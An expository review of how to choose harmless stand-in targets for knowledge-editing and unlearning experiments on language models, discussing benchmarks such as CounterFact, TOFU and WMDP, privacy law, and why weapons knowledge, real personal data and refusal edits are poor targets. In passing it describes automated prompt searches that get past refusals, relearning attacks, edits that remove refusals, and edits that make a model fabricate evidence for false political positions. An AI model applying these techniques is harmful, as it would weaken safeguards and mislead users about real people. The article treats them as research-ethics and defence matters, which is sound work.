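# Choosing harmless targets for knowledge-editing and unlearning experiments on language models

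## What editing and unlearning experiments do, and what a target is

Researchers use knowledge editing and unlearning to change a language model after its training. Editing gives the model a new answer to a specific factual question. Unlearning makes the model behave as if it had never learned certain material. These methods are useful because facts go out of date, people ask companies to delete their personal data, and some of what a model learns from the internet could help someone do serious harm. Privacy was the first of these motives. Lizzo and Heck (2026) recount in *Unlearning in LLMs* that early work on unlearning tried to delete individual training examples from deployed systems, well before anyone applied the idea to large language models.

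To test an editing or unlearning method, an experimenter has to choose a target, which is the fact, secret, skill or rule that the method will change or remove. Experimenters often should not work with the targets that motivate the research, because doing so could spread dangerous knowledge or expose real people. They can instead use a stand-in, a harmless target that takes the place of a harmful or private one.

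### How a model holds a fact

A language model is a large network of numbers, called weights, that turns text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the weights to make the real continuation more probable. The network contains no list of facts. When a model continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it computes that answer from its weights.

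In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where that arithmetic happens. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the subject's name, which usually made the model get the answer wrong. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the normal run, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Apart from the states just before the answer, where an effect was expected, restoration helped most in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Most of the effect there came through the feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position in the text separately. Restoring these layers recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of probability on average, compared with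 1.6 for attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions.

Later work mostly supports this view, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) considers existing studies strong evidence that feed-forward layers are a main store of facts. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms it for GPT-type models but reports another model in which attention accounts for most of the important effects. An edit may therefore fail because of the model, regardless of the target.

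Facts enter a model's weights during pretraining or fine-tuning. Pretraining is the long main run on a very large body of text, and the facts learned there are pretrained knowledge. The capital of France, for example, appears thousands of times in that text, in many kinds of sentences. Fine-tuning is a short extra phase on a much smaller set of examples, and it adds fine-tuned knowledge. Experimenters rarely control pretraining but can control every line of the fine-tuning data, so they usually use fine-tuning for insertion, which means training a model on invented material so that there is something known to edit or remove.

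### Editing one fact

Researchers usually write a fact to be edited as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing Paris with Rome.

Three checks have become standard, under slightly different names from paper to paper. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, define them as follows:

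- Reliability (or efficacy): the model gives the new answer to the question that the experimenter edited.
- Generalizability: it also gives the new answer when the question has different wording, for instance "The landmark known as the Eiffel Tower can be found in".
- Locality (or specificity): it gives its old answers to everything else.

"Everything else" is too large to test, so the choice of sample matters. The informative sample is neighbour facts, which are close to the target in topic or form and should stay unchanged. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. A distant question tests much less, because a model can answer it correctly even when the edit has damaged neighbour facts. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) illustrates the checks with an edit to the fictional universe Superman belongs to, and its unrelated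 question is who holds the Major League Baseball home run record. A model could answer that correctly even if it now placed every other superhero in the wrong universe.

Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on zsRE, an older question set whose locality items can be about anything. The model scored 24.2% on those items before editing and 23.2% after plain fine-tuning on the new fact, which looks like almost no damage. They then built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, each with two rephrasings and ten prompts about other subjects that share the original object. On the prompts about other subjects, the same model fell from 78.1% to 40.4% after the same kind of fine-tuning.

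The neighbour check is still the hardest to pass. *KLOD* (2026) reports an editor that made 3,000 edits in a row to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On CounterFact, the edited model gave the new answer 99.7% of the time, but its locality score was only 44.75, and that was the best of the editing methods compared. Long runs of edits can also undo the edits themselves. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced for changing a single fact, is among the older editors that lose almost all efficacy on CounterFact in *ALOE* (2026), which tests runs of up to 1,301 edits.

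### Unlearning a body of material

Unlearning starts from two sets of examples. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set represents what it should keep. In the classical formulation, the two sets together make up the whole training set. Researchers judge success by comparing the unlearned model with a reference model trained by the same procedure without the target.

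Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the definition in full. Training has randomness in it, so the comparison is between two distributions of models: those that unlearning produces and those that retraining on the retain set produces. Exact unlearning requires the distributions to be identical. A common relaxation borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one record can affect a result. For every set S of possible models it requires

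Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model in S] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell an unlearned model from one that never saw the forget set.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out that unlearning, unlike editing, has no new answer fixed in advance. It is not obvious what a model should reply about something it never learned, so the standard is whatever the reference model replies. That model may guess, and the guess may be right. Yoon and colleagues therefore conclude that a lower score on the forget set is not always better. A model that refuses every question scores near zero but can still behave very differently from the reference model.

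Hardly anyone can afford to repeat the pretraining of a large model to see how it would have turned out without a few documents. Yoon and colleagues accept substitutes if the experimenter states them openly, such as retraining at a smaller scale or using the last copy of the model saved before it was trained on the forget set. Invented material mostly avoids the problem, because a second fine-tuning run without the target takes little compute. That is much of the appeal of TOFU, the best-known invented data set.

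Most methods that change the weights by training minimise some version of one expression, here in the simple form that *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) gives:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so it grows when the model gets worse at predicting text it should keep. The forget loss grows when the model still shows the material it should lose. The number λ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. A small λ removes material aggressively but does more collateral damage, while a large λ preserves the model well but may remove little. Some versions add another term, such as the optional penalty for moving far from the original model in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026).

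Methods differ mainly in the forget loss, and *CiPO* (2026) sets out the common choices.

- Gradient ascent takes the ordinary training loss on the forget set and reverses its sign, so that training makes the original answers less probable.
- Refusal-style training teaches the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the original answer.
- Representation-based methods work on the model's internal states and push those that forget-set text produces towards something uninformative, such as a random vector.

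Gradient ascent has a weakness because its loss has no lower bound: the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Lizzo and Heck call such methods notoriously unstable at scale. Refusal-style training has a different weakness because a model that declines to answer may still retain the knowledge in full.

The retain term is there because a gradient update that removes one fact can also weaken others. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the weight change that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" and compared it with the change that would unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid". By their measure of similarity, unlearning the French fact unlearned the Spanish one 84% as strongly. One of the many ways to make "Paris" less likely after those words is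 to unlearn what "capital" means. Unlearning experiments should therefore include neighbour facts, just as editing experiments should.

### Removing examples or removing knowledge

The word "unlearning" is used for two different tasks. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. They reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that those examples represent, including whatever the model learned about it from other data. The reference model for untraining is one trained on everything except the forget set. For unlearning in their sense, it is one never trained on any example of the concept, even though the method is given only some of those examples.

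Their illustration uses a small data set of shapes, with two circles and a star in the forget set. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly because many other circles remain in the data, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After perfect unlearning, it fails on every circle and every star. The same forget set therefore has different correct outcomes under untraining and unlearning.

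Yoon and colleagues propose swapping the names and reserving "machine unlearning" for deleting a specified data set. Researchers commonly ignore both proposals and call everything unlearning. The reference model is therefore a better guide than the title to which task a paper attempted.

An untraining experiment needs a target made up of known documents, preferably with content that occurs nowhere else. If the same information is common throughout the remaining data, the reference model has it too, and the right result is no visible change. A sensible test for these experiments is whether an outsider can detect that the forget set was in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues warn against relying on that test when the goal is to remove a concept, since a model can show no trace of the particular examples and still retain the concept.

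Removing knowledge requires a target with a boundary, which is hard to define even for plain facts. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has forgotten "Paris is the capital of France" should still agree that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Researchers have to decide such cases before the experiment starts, and then write test questions that do not appear in the forget set.

Skills are harder still, because a model can learn much of a skill from material that never demonstrates it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a chess model on recorded games but left every reply to a check out of the training loss. When there were several legal replies, the one the model ranked highest matched the move played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. The model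 was much worse at keeping to legal moves, and put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for the fully trained model. A reference model can therefore still have much of the target skill, and unlearning this one until the model ranked legal replies at random would remove too much.

### Why the choice of target matters

The same method can look strong or weak depending on what it has to remove. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran two matched comparisons, one of real and invented faces and one of real and invented landmarks, on models that take images as well as text. The models knew the real items from pretraining and learned the invented ones through fine-tuning. With one unlearning method and identical settings, knowledge of the invented items collapsed within the first pass over the data, while knowledge of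 the real ones faded much more slowly. An experimenter who tested only the invented faces would have reported that the method was fast and effective.

Chew and colleagues offer part of an explanation. For fine-tuned knowledge a perfect solution always exists, because restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes the target and no other knowledge. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier state, and under the assumptions of their proof, removing it always removes some other knowledge too. An experiment on inserted material can therefore show that a method undoes a recent addition, but whether the method can remove pretrained knowledge needs a separate test. *PULSE* (2025) observes that TOFU and several similar benchmarks do not include one. The layout of the inserted text also matters. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that a fact was significantly harder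 to unlearn when the fine-tuning data had mixed it into the same passage as material to keep.

Harmless targets come in four kinds. The first is ordinary facts, such as the location of a tower or the fictional universe of a superhero. The model learned these in pretraining, so the experimenter doesn't have to insert them and can test a method on pretrained knowledge. They suit editing well, but they have a drawback for unlearning. Nobody can say which documents taught the model the fact, so nobody can train a true reference model without those documents. The second kind is invented relations, which are facts about people, companies and connections that do not exist. The experimenter inserts them, so he or she knows every sentence in which they occur and can train a reference model without them.

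Synthetic secrets, such as made-up passwords and card numbers, are the natural choice for untraining because a model could not have learned a random string from any other source. They also simplify testing. Chew and colleagues accept that checking a model on the examples it unlearned may be adequate when the target is an exact string, though not when it is a landmark, which can be photographed from any angle. The last family, harmless skills or rules, stands in for dangerous capabilities. Examples are replying to check in chess and writing in the programming language Rust, which Marosi and Antal filtered out of the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model. No list of questions can cover a whole skill, so the test has to use new tasks, such as writing programs the model has not seen, scored by whether they compile.

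## Which targets to rule out, and why

Dangerous capabilities, real personal data and a model's refusals are unsuitable targets for ordinary research on editing and unlearning. The reasons differ because an experiment can do harm at four points. The data set may be harmful to collect or share. The changed model may be harmful to use or release. Someone may misuse the published method on another model. The test may require the model to produce the harmful material. Serious harm at any of these points is enough to rule out a target.

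### Dangerous capabilities

The main problem with experiments that remove dangerous knowledge is the forget set. Even if the experiment succeeds and leaves a less dangerous model, a good forget set for weapons knowledge is a well-organised collection of that knowledge. Broad coverage and little irrelevant text make it better for unlearning, but also more useful to someone who wants to learn about weapons.

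A forget set can also be used to restore the knowledge it was meant to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology text with possible weapons uses out of the pretraining data of several models, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on 24,453 documents that an earlier project had assembled as a forget set. They suggest that good training data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power, because the earlier project had spent more than $200,000 on its documents and test questions. A freely available forget set for a real weapon would remove that obstacle. The documents they used were fairly harmless, but O'Brien and colleagues still withheld their filtered pretraining data set.

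Biosecurity researchers have the same concern about models trained on DNA instead of text. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), some developers left virology data out of such models, but outsiders can fine-tune the models on that data if it is still on the web.

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a forget set as textbook chapters, given only the name of a subject. The results often came close to those from expert-compiled sets. Automation makes forget sets easier to produce but no safer, because for a truly dangerous subject the output would be a textbook on it.

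The changed model is usually safer than the original, unless the experiment begins by inserting a dangerous target. That makes the model more dangerous than it was, and the unlearning that follows may fail.

Published removal methods are mostly protective. The risk comes from testing whether removed knowledge can return, because researchers have to develop ways to restore it, and these may also work on other models. O'Brien and colleagues limited this risk by using only kinds of attack that were already public.

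Testing is harder to make safe. To show that knowledge is gone, an experimenter has to try seriously to extract it, and make the same attempt on the original model for comparison. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, did this with two fairly safe questions, using an automated search for prompts that get past a model's refusals. The search drew the answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Without the result from the original model, the gibberish would be weak evidence that the knowledge was gone. But if the questions had been about building a real weapon, the original model would have printed the instructions.

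### WMDP and its questions near the hazard

Li and colleagues designed the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) so that researchers could measure dangerous knowledge without publishing it. WMDP has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity.

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do. Red is knowledge that would directly help someone build a weapon. Yellow lies between the two and includes subjects such as expert-level virology. All the questions in WMDP are yellow. Li and colleagues hope that a method that removes yellow knowledge will also remove red knowledge, so that nobody has to write the red knowledge down.

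Some yellow questions cover a precursor to the hazard. For example, research on making pathogens more dangerous comes before the development of new viruses, so a model that lost the first would also lose much of the second. In chemistry, a single topic can contain both harmless and very sensitive questions, and the yellow questions are near the boundary between them. Other yellow questions cover one component of a hazard, such as the payload, the trigger or the method of infection that a cyberweapon needs.

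To screen the questions, experts in each field flagged any they considered sensitive, and the authors dropped every one they flagged. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then helped check the whole set against American export controls. The authors also accepted that a public benchmark could not list every worrying area of biology, because such a list can itself be sensitive.

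Li and colleagues also tested the proxy privately, using 122 biology questions that the screening had removed as too sensitive to publish. They applied their own unlearning method, RMU, to a model with 7 billion parameters. RMU disrupts the model's internal states on forget-set text. Accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on the private questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence that the public questions track the private ones, but it comes from one model and one subject. Both sets also came from the same writing process, so they may share any flaws in the answer options.

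O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model could therefore score well above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology, and an experimenter could mistake this for knowledge that unlearning had failed to remove. To reduce the problem, the researchers discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

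Even without shortcuts, WMDP measures knowledge, not the ability to do harm. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds that the chemistry questions do not show whether a model would give dangerous help in a conversation or could carry out a multi-step task. These limits matter more as scores rise. Four recent open models in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored 78% to 86% on biology and 65% to 77% on chemistry, but those scores alone do not show how dangerous the models are.

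A low WMDP score also does not show that a method removed only what it should. After RMU, the same 7-billion-parameter model lost just one percentage point on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects. But its accuracy dropped sharply on two of those subjects, virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

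WMDP is still in regular use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, tests a new unlearning method on its biology and cybersecurity material. WMDP is much safer than a collection of real weapons knowledge, but it is not as harmless as a set of invented biographies. The biology forget set is available only on request, through CAIS and SecureBio's form *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*. Applicants must give their affiliations, name all collaborators and agree not to pass the documents on. Most early work on a method can use a harmless skill instead.

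### Real personal data

Article 4(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the same law, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, directly or indirectly (Korff, 2025). How likely a means is to be used depends on factors such as its cost, the time it takes and the available technology (Recital 26, activeMind.legal). Information that no longer allows identification is anonymous, and the GDPR does not cover it.

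The definition of personal data is broader than many experimenters expect. If someone replaces each name in real medical records with a code and uses the result as a forget set, the records are still personal data for anyone who holds the key to the codes. Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data (Article 4(1) GDPR)* explains that the same records may be anonymous for a recipient who has no way to link them to people. That depends on what else the recipient can find out, since a rare illness, a small town and a date may together be enough to identify a patient.

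In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing into law that whether information is personal data depends on who holds it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The change would make little difference to most editing and unlearning data sets about real people, because they contain names.

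#### When a model contains personal data

A model can fall under the same law as its training data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, asks regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, rather than assume that it always is (EDPB, 2024). A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and also very unlikely that someone could obtain such data, intentionally or not, by querying it. Regulators must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use.

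An unlearning experiment on real people's records begins by training a model to answer questions about those people, because otherwise there would be nothing to remove. A determined questioner may still be able to get the answers from the model after unlearning. Anyone who publishes either version of the model could therefore be publishing personal data.

The law allows some such research. The slides from EDPB (2025) show that the Opinion also discusses when developers can rely on a legitimate interest as their legal basis. How regulators will apply the law to language models is uncertain. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but Xu and colleagues note that a court later overturned the decision. Researchers who can use invented people instead avoid these legal questions.

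#### Public information

The legal definition of personal data has no exception for facts that anyone can look up, although researchers sometimes treat such facts as safe to use. Legiscope's *Basic Terms and Definitions* gives the example of a name in a public business directory, which is personal data although it is not private. A forget set also brings together details that few people would ever combine, such as a person's employer, street, former spouse and court case, which may each be public on a different website. The set stays in circulation even after the person has had one of the original pages taken down.

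Testing what a model knows about a real person causes a similar problem. A person who asks a company to delete their data cannot see what the model has memorised, so the request may miss some of it. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by questioning a model repeatedly about a person, asking for more detail on each answer, and keeping the claims that the model repeats consistently. The resulting forget set matches what the model knows, but it is also a file on the person, and the same procedure could produce one for somebody who never asked for it.

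Kim and colleagues demonstrated the underlying problem with 20 of the fictitious authors in TOFU. They divided the facts about each one into three groups: facts that the model had learned and the deletion request covered, facts that it had learned but the request left out, and facts that it had never seen but the request covered. When they unlearned only the first group, the probability that the model gave to the correct answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for that group, but only to 0.624 for the facts that the request had left out. It fell about as far, to 0.658, for authors unrelated to the request, so forgetting had not spread from one fact about a person to the others. When the request also included facts that the model had never seen, the probability for unrelated authors fell further, to 0.412.

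Here invented people were better for the science as well as safer, because the experiment requires control over which facts the model has seen.

### False claims about living people

Knowledge editing can wrong a living person even when it involves no private information. Experimenters usually replace a true answer with a false one, which harms no one when the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. But if they successfully edit in a made-up criminal conviction for a living person, the model will state it as fact however users word the question. Several common editing benchmarks contain real people, so experimenters have to check for such items before using them.

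In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,178 documented political positions of 261 American public figures and tried to reverse each one in two language models. The eight editing methods they tested often produced only a superficial change. For example, one edited model generated a claim that a politician supported an absolute right to own guns, followed by a description of her work on a law against certain guns.

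The paper then presents a method that makes an edited model offer evidence for the false position without any special instruction. An answer gets the top score if it states the false position and consistently supports it with evidence such as quotations, actions or news reports. Because the position is the reverse of the real one, the model will usually have invented that evidence.

The list of reversed positions does little harm on its own, because any reader can see that the positions were reversed. An edited model could mislead voters if someone released it, and the published method makes such manipulation more convincing. Cao and colleagues say they want to raise awareness of the threat and help others build defences. That aim is reasonable, and an invented politician would not fully serve it, because the model would have learned no speeches or votes for the edit to contradict. But the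 experimenters could have used a politician who died two centuries ago. They could then have studied the same conflict between an edit and what the model learned in pretraining, without attributing false views to people who may be standing for election.

### Refusal edits

A refusal edit makes a model stop declining harmful requests. Unlike the other excluded targets, it creates a hazard by succeeding. Better removal of weapons knowledge makes a model safer, but the better a method removes refusals, the more dangerous the model becomes, and no version of the result is safe to share. Work reviewed by O'Brien and colleagues shows that small changes to a model's weights can undo its safety training.

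A published method is more dangerous here than the individual model. It can work on models that other people have already downloaded, and developers cannot recall those copies. This greatly weakens the usual defence of security research, which is that disclosure lets developers fix the flaw.

Measuring success also causes harm. An experimenter has to send the edited model requests that it should decline, then judge whether the replies would really help someone do harm. Checking only for apologies may give the wrong score, since a reply without an apology can still be nonsense. A careful evaluation therefore needs a set of harmful requests and produces a set of useful harmful answers, and the experimenter would have to protect both afterwards.

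Much of the scientific interest is in how a model stores a rule about when to answer, and whether editing one rule affects others. A study of these questions can use a harmless rule in place of refusal, but probably not a harmless fact. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data filtering affects knowledge, which a model has to get from particular documents, differently from a general tendency such as going along with harmful requests. They offer this as a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to use another behaviour, not a fact, as the stand-in for refusal.

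### Borderline cases

#### Public figures

Facts about public figures are personal data, just like facts about anyone else, and political opinions belong to the special categories that the GDPR protects more strictly. The risk depends on what the experiment does with the fact. If an experimenter edits the location of a parliament and then checks that the model still names the right prime minister, the model only repeats a well-known truth. An edit that changes the prime minister's views puts a false claim into the model. Experimenters should therefore not target facts about living public figures. They can use uncontroversial facts about these people as neighbour facts if an invented person wouldn't work.

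#### The dead

The GDPR does not apply to people who have died, although EU countries can make their own rules. This makes historical figures good subjects for editing. For example, changing a medieval astronomer's birthplace to another town is harmless. People who died recently need more care, because information about them may also be about living relatives, as with an inherited disease or a family dispute. Edits about distant events also need care, because they can harm living people if they deny a massacre or blame it on the victims.

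#### Copyrighted fiction

Fiction is an acceptable target if the experimenter writes about the story instead of copying it. Facts about fictional characters harm no one, and models often know them well from pretraining. But a forget set made of long passages copies the author's work, and a test that asks the model to recite them may copy it again. When Zhu and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, their machine-written textbook chapters about the series consistently worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the novels did. They tested the result with multiple-choice questions, which do not require the model to reproduce any of the text.

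#### Old leaked data

Stolen emails and passwords do not become anonymous after years online, because the legal test is whether someone can identify the people in them. Some of those people still use the same password, and many never learned of the leak. Every new data set that includes the material spreads it further, and a made-up password works just as well in an experiment. The Hubble researchers planted court records in training text to study memorisation. These records are a milder case because courts publish them deliberately, but they still describe real people, often at the worst moment of their lives.

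#### Medical advice

Real medical facts are unsuitable targets, even though most are neither private nor secret, because the changed model could be dangerous. If an experimenter changes the safe dose that a model gives for a common medicine and the model later reaches a user, that user could be poisoned. An invented medicine for an invented disease avoids this risk because nobody can take it.

Real medical knowledge is more useful for testing what a model should keep than as a target for editing or unlearning. When Zhu and colleagues used RMU and the WMDP forget set to remove biosecurity knowledge from one model, its accuracy on college medicine questions fell from 57.8% to 44.3%.

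### The case for a controlled final check

Many safety researchers will object that a method is unproven until someone has tested it on the real hazard. The comparison of real and invented faces by Chew and colleagues is good evidence for this objection. A company that tested only on invented material could release a model, wrongly believing that its dangerous knowledge was gone. WMDP also supports the objection, because Li and colleagues could show that their public questions were a reasonable proxy only by testing a model on questions they considered too dangerous to publish.

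Not everyone who develops a method needs the real hazardous material. Most of the work consists of trying out loss functions, choosing settings and finding out why a method fails, and researchers can do nearly all of it on harmless stand-ins. The real material is necessary at the end, when a method has already worked on harmless targets and someone wants to use it for protection. A few groups with secure systems and a legitimate reason to hold the material can run that final test and report a score without releasing the questions or the model's answers. The private test for WMDP used only 122 questions.

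Li and colleagues propose giving the public an unlearned model and letting approved users, such as virology researchers, use the original after the provider checks their identity and intentions. Parts of such a system exist. Under Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, researchers apply to use restricted keywords or sequences and may wait up to 30 days for approval. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who helped write a framework for controlling dangerous biological data, told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post such data anonymously.

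The right group to run these experiments depends on the target. For personal data, it is usually the company that received the deletion request, which already holds the data and has a duty to deal with the request. For refusals, it is the model's developer or a government institute working with the developer, and the altered copy of the model should never leave their systems.

Li and colleagues created a public benchmark partly because other scientists can't examine or improve private evaluations. A controlled group that keeps its questions secret can reduce this problem by publishing how it ran the test, how many questions it used and how uncertain the score is. It should also limit how often the same developers can submit a method, since they could otherwise adjust it until it passed the hidden questions while leaving most of the related knowledge in the model. If a method fails, its developers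 will learn little more than its low score. They then have to find the cause using harmless material, which works only if their stand-in reproduces whatever made the real target difficult.

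## What a harmless stand-in must preserve

A stand-in is useful if methods succeed or fail on it as they would on the real target. The two can be about unrelated subjects, but they must share the features that determine how training changes the model.

### Why harmless targets can work

Training changes weights by a fixed calculation. In plain gradient descent, a piece of text changes the weights W of one layer by

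ΔW = −η · Σ g_t a_tᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens t. Here a_t stands for the activations, the internal numbers that enter the layer at token t. The gradient g_t measures how much the loss would change if the layer's outputs changed, and η sets the size of the step. Each weight therefore changes in proportion to an activation multiplied by a gradient. Both depend on the tokens, the model's current weights and the loss that the experimenter chose.

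In the formula, whether a text is dangerous or private can affect the update only through the text's wording or what the model has already learned. A real woman's address and an invented woman's address produce similar updates if the sentences are alike and the model has learned as much about one woman as the other.

Sondej and Yang's experiment on the capital of France supports this argument. The activations just before the answer were very similar to those for other facts. They used the capital of Italy to identify the rows and columns of the weight matrix that did collateral damage, and left those out of the update. Damage to the fact about Spain was then 5% as large as the effect on a reworded French fact, compared with 33% when they left out individual weights instead.

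The problem they demonstrated on capital cities led them to a more refined method based on the same idea. They tested it much closer to the hazard, on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. They also ran a relearning test, which retrains an unlearned model on some material to see whether other removed material comes back. The drop in accuracy that remained after this retraining was more than 30 times as large as with the best existing method they tried.

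### Where substitution fails

Safety training is the clearest reason a harmless stand-in can behave differently from a harmful target. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three such models had one internal signal for the harmfulness of a request and another for refusing it. A harmless question, such as one about volcanoes, would normally trigger neither, so the activations and the update differ even if the experimenter matches the loss and the sentence format. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) reports that unlearning a few harmful answers also suppressed unrelated harmful answers, apparently because the model represents them as a group. An experiment with a harmless stand-in would probably underestimate this spread.

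The problem is likely to be smaller for knowledge than for behaviour. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that the training that turns a base model into a chat model largely preserves where the model stores facts but considerably changes its internal signal for refusal.

Atil and colleagues also tried using a loss designed to remove dangerous knowledge to reduce toxic language. Toxicity fell by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for a loss designed to reduce it. Success at removing facts is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove a tendency, so facts are the wrong kind of stand-in for testing that.

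A list of facts is also a poor stand-in for a skill. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematics problems. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with a 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with a 35-billion-parameter model, but almost never for the mathematics problems. A document that influenced one mathematics problem usually had a similar influence on others of the same type, and the top documents often demonstrated a method in formulas or code, so unlearning a list of answers could leave that method intact.

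Some removal techniques also depend on the target being a skill. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) found that questions requiring the same skill produce internal states that lie close together. They made the model abstain whenever a question produced a state in the chosen skill's region. In most tests, performance on the chosen skill, such as Python programming, dropped by over 80%, while other abilities dropped by less than 10%. Questions about a list of unrelated facts might not share such a region, which would make the list an unfair test of this technique.

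Even two targets of the same kind can differ in how often the model has seen them. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, 2025) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating one group's biographies ten times as often as the other's. They then used question-and-answer pairs to unlearn facts such as each person's employer. In their smallest model, accuracy on the questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model completed biographies instead, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy for the frequent group.

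Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern with real capitals, book authors and other facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose pretraining text is public. Frequent facts were harder to unlearn, as experiments with invented biographies had predicted. This is good evidence that careful stand-ins can work, though the pattern is also a reason to avoid careless ones.

A harmless stand-in must also preserve the connections between facts. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) points out that most tests of editing and unlearning use isolated facts, while real knowledge is interconnected. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that how tightly a fact was tied to others predicted what leaked after unlearning, in both a fictional and a non-fictional domain. Whether tighter ties meant more or less leakage depended on the unlearning method. An experimenter therefore can't assume that isolated facts make a test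 easier, or correct for their isolation by a fixed amount.

### The properties to look for

A good stand-in has as many of the following properties as the experiment allows.

- Known true answer: the experimenter can mark every reply right or wrong. The birthplace of an invented novelist qualifies, but whether she wrote well does not.
- Known source: the experimenter can list every sentence that taught the model the answer. This is possible for a birthplace that occurs in three inserted sentences, but not for the capital of France.
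- Absence before insertion: the model cannot give the answer until the experimenter trains it to. The 200 invented authors in TOFU meet this condition. The 200 famous people in RWKU, another benchmark that *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes, do not, because its designers wanted people whom models already knew.
- Available reference model: the experimenter can train a second copy without the target. For an invented contract, that copy shows what a model says about the signing date when it has never seen it.
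- Low guess rate: a model without the knowledge will rarely be right. "In which year was she born?" is better than "Was she born before 1950?"
- Independence between items: no item reveals the answer to another. If the data set says that a bakery is in Leeds, the city where its baker works is not an independent item.
- Realistic neighbour facts: the model has really learned similar facts that it should keep. For an invented dentist, these could be the birthplaces of her invented colleagues.
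- Matched frequency and format: the model meets the target about as often as the real one, and in the same kind of text. If a real address appears in 30 forum posts, the experimenter writes 30 forum posts containing the invented address.

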